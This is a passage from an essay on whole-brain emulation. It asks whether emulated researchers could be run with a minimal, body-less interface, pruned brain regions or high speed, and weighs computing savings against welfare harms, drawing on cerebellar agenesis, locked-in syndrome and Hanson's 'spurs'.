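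Engineers might instead run the emulated researcher in a good simulated body, record what that person wrote, and train a small neural network to write the same things. The network might not need a body, because it would be imitating somebody who had one. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, though, it would be closer to a simulation than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary. It might give the right answers for an afternoon but fail to show how the person's views would have developed over a year.

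Even at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, some ways of saving computing are gentler on the person than a minimal interface. If shortcuts such as rigid bones and less detail at the edges of vision cut the computing for the body and world to a tenth, the body and world would add 6% to the brain's computing instead of 60%, and the person would keep every sense.

### Leaving out parts of the brain

Removing brain tissue that mainly serves the body might save more computing. The obvious candidate is the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and found 69 billion of them, or 80%, in the cerebellum and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

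Counting neurons exaggerates the saving from removing the cerebellum, because synapses take up most of the computing resources in a conventional model. The great majority of cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only about four short branches for receiving signals. Their main targets are roughly 15 million much larger Purkinje cells. If each Purkinje cell receives 200,000 contacts, that makes 3 trillion synapses, about 2% of the brain's total. Some estimates of the number of contacts are several times higher, and this calculation leaves out other cell types, so the true share could approach a tenth. Either way, removing four fifths of the neurons would free only a small part of the memory.

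The calculation is different for event-driven software, which does no processing for idle synapses. Neurons then account for most of the processing, and removing the cerebellum would save about three quarters of it. But that assumes the model simulates granule cells in as much detail as other neurons. Using a simpler model for these simple cells would save much of the same processing without removing anything.

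A few people have been born without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. She hadn't spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady, slurred her words slightly and had a mild intellectual impairment. She was married and had a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American with the same condition, had an office job and lived on his own. His speech and movements were unusual, and he had needed a lot of training to learn things other children pick up by themselves. His sister said he was a good listener but not introspective.

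These cases show that a person can live, hold a job and form relationships without a cerebellum. They are weaker evidence that one could safely be deleted from a scanned adult, because the rest of the brain had developed without it from the start, much as KS's brain developed without touch. Adults who suffer cerebellar damage are a closer comparison. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 such patients, many of whom had trouble with planning, spatial reasoning and language. Some became emotionally flat, and others behaved in disinhibited or childish ways. These problems would be serious in an emulated researcher chosen for careful judgement.

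The sensory and motor parts of the cortex hold many more synapses. Vision takes up roughly a quarter of the human cortex, and touch and movement together perhaps another seventh. Removing the visual areas would leave a researcher unable to read or picture a diagram. The areas for touch and movement look more expendable, and deleting them might stop the brain from expecting signals from the body. But damage to nearby regions, especially in the right hemisphere, can leave patients convinced that their own arm belongs to someone else. An emulated person whose limbs felt foreign might develop the same delusion.

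Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether engineers can emulate a region such as the cortex in isolation. Their definition of a whole-brain model requires at least 90% of the neurons, so a model without the cerebellum wouldn't qualify.

### Thinking faster than the world

An emulated researcher might have to use a minimal interface because of its speed, even if that saved no computing. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for his emulated workers. At that rate, a 50-millisecond network delay feels like 50 seconds.

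| Event in the outside world | How long it feels at 5 times human speed | How long it feels at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A network delay of 50 milliseconds | A quarter of a second | 50 seconds |
| A pause of 0.2 seconds before a reply | 1 second | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A five-second sentence | 25 seconds | 83 minutes |
| A one-hour meeting | 5 hours | 42 days |

According to Google's *The science of why remote meetings don't feel the same*, a half-second delay is enough to disrupt turn-taking in an ordinary video call. Talking with a living person would be tedious but possible for an emulation running at five times human speed, and hopeless at 1,000 times. A full-sized robot body would also be too slow at that speed, because an arm that takes half a second to reach a cup would seem to take more than eight minutes. Hanson calculates that a body would have to be about a millimetre tall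 to feel natural to someone running that fast.

Two emulated people can still meet if their hardware is close enough. Hanson puts the limit at 15 kilometres for people running at 1,000 times human speed. Light covers that distance in 50 microseconds, which would feel like 50 milliseconds to them. The body simulator would have to run on the same machines as the brain model or right beside them. If touch needs 1,000 updates per second of the person's own time, then at this speed it needs a million per second of real time.

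A fast researcher would therefore deal with living people mainly through written messages, which don't need an immediate reply. The researcher could still have a body, a room and equally fast colleagues, because a local simulation can supply all of these without contact with the outside. Running everything 1,000 times faster multiplies the computing power needed for the body and the brain by the same amount, so the body's share stays just as small.

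These speeds are a long way off. The 86-billion-neuron model that Lu and colleagues ran on about 14,000 graphics chips was roughly 120 times slower than a living brain. A person running at that rate would have the opposite problem, because a visitor's five-second sentence would seem to last a twenty-fourth of a second. Text would work here too. Everyone except a living visitor could also slow to the same speed for a meeting.

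### People who work through a narrow channel

Defenders of a minimal interface can point to people with locked-in syndrome. A brainstem stroke usually causes it by cutting the pathways that carry commands to the muscles. The person is awake and can think, but can typically only blink and move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, wrote the memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* in this state, blinking one eye to choose letters as an assistant read out the alphabet.

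Many people with locked-in syndrome say their lives are good. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of the French locked-in syndrome association. Members rated their well-being from −5, for the worst period of their life, to +5, for the best period before the illness. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 counted as happy, with a median of +3, and 18 as unhappy, with a median of −4. People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappy people tended to be more anxious and more frustrated about getting around, recreation and not recovering speech.

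The survey went to 168 people, and the most miserable may have been the least likely to reply. Of those who replied, 58% said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. Still, the results are strong evidence that a person can live well with almost no way to act.

Such a person can also communicate quickly with a brain implant. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on Casey Harrell, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech let a computer work out what he was trying to say. It got 97.5% of words right and let him converse at about 32 words a minute. An emulation could do at least as well, since the software could read every neuron instead of relying on a few hundred electrodes.

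But all these people still have broad sensory input, even though their output is narrow. The stroke that causes locked-in syndrome often spares the pathways for touch and proprioception, which run further back in the brainstem. A locked-in person can usually feel the bed, an itch or someone's hand, and can hear and see. Their heart, lungs, gut and hormones still send signals to the brain. ALS also mainly affects movement. A text-only interface would remove most of this input, so these people's well-being is weak evidence of how someone would fare with one.

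The nearest case to a text-only life is a man with ALS whom Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described in 2022. He had lost even reliable eye movements, but he learned to raise and lower the pitch of a tone by changing the activity near electrodes in his motor cortex, and used it to choose letters, at about one a minute. His life was still far from text-only, because he could hear his family and had a body to attend to. Many of his messages concerned his body, and he used some of them to make himself more comfortable, for example by telling his carers how to position his head.

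### Short shifts and full bodies

An employer might give researchers a thin interface at work and a full body for the rest of the day. At 10¹⁹ FLOPS, this would save at most about two seconds' worth of computing in a ten-hour shift. It would also make researchers switch bodies twice a day, which could be a problem if switching is what makes some headset users feel detached. A thin interface would make more sense as a choice, since some people concentrate better without a view. An emulated researcher could dim the room and mute the street but keep the chair, their breathing and their hands.

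Running emulations for short periods would save far more than the 0.006% available from simplifying their bodies. Hanson expects most work to go to "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day, finish a task and then end or retire. Many would last only an hour of subjective time. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because they never need evenings, weekends or a night's sleep.

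An employer could combine the two by giving the spurs no body, but this might harm even short-lived copies. Spurs might end before deprivation impaired their thinking, which mostly took days in experiments. But some volunteers reported distorted perceptions after 15 minutes in a dark, silent chamber, and they still had bodies. A spur copied from someone sitting comfortably at a desk would suddenly lose their limbs and heartbeat. Its whole existence would fall within the first hour, which might be the worst, as it was for Ian Waterman when his illness began.

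Short runs are easier to test. Operators could compare a spur on the minimal interface with a copy in a full body, for exactly as long as they meant to use the interface. That would be much better evidence than anyone could have for a year-long run, but it would only cover tasks like the ones in the test. A new spur also can't build on what an earlier one learned unless somebody wrote it down. A researcher trying to solve a hard problem may need weeks to develop half-formed ideas, so the same person has to keep running and needs somewhere to live outside working hours.

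Company would take up most of the computing in such a life. Hanson notes that intelligent characters usually need too much computing to include in a virtual world, because an extra emulated person needs as much as the first. A language model could now play a shopkeeper with a tiny fraction of that, but might be a poor substitute for a friend. Colleagues who are running anyway could provide real company with the least extra computing. An employer who copied a whole team together, as Hanson expects, would need almost no more computing to let them stay friends, provided the team had a room to meet in and faces to recognise.
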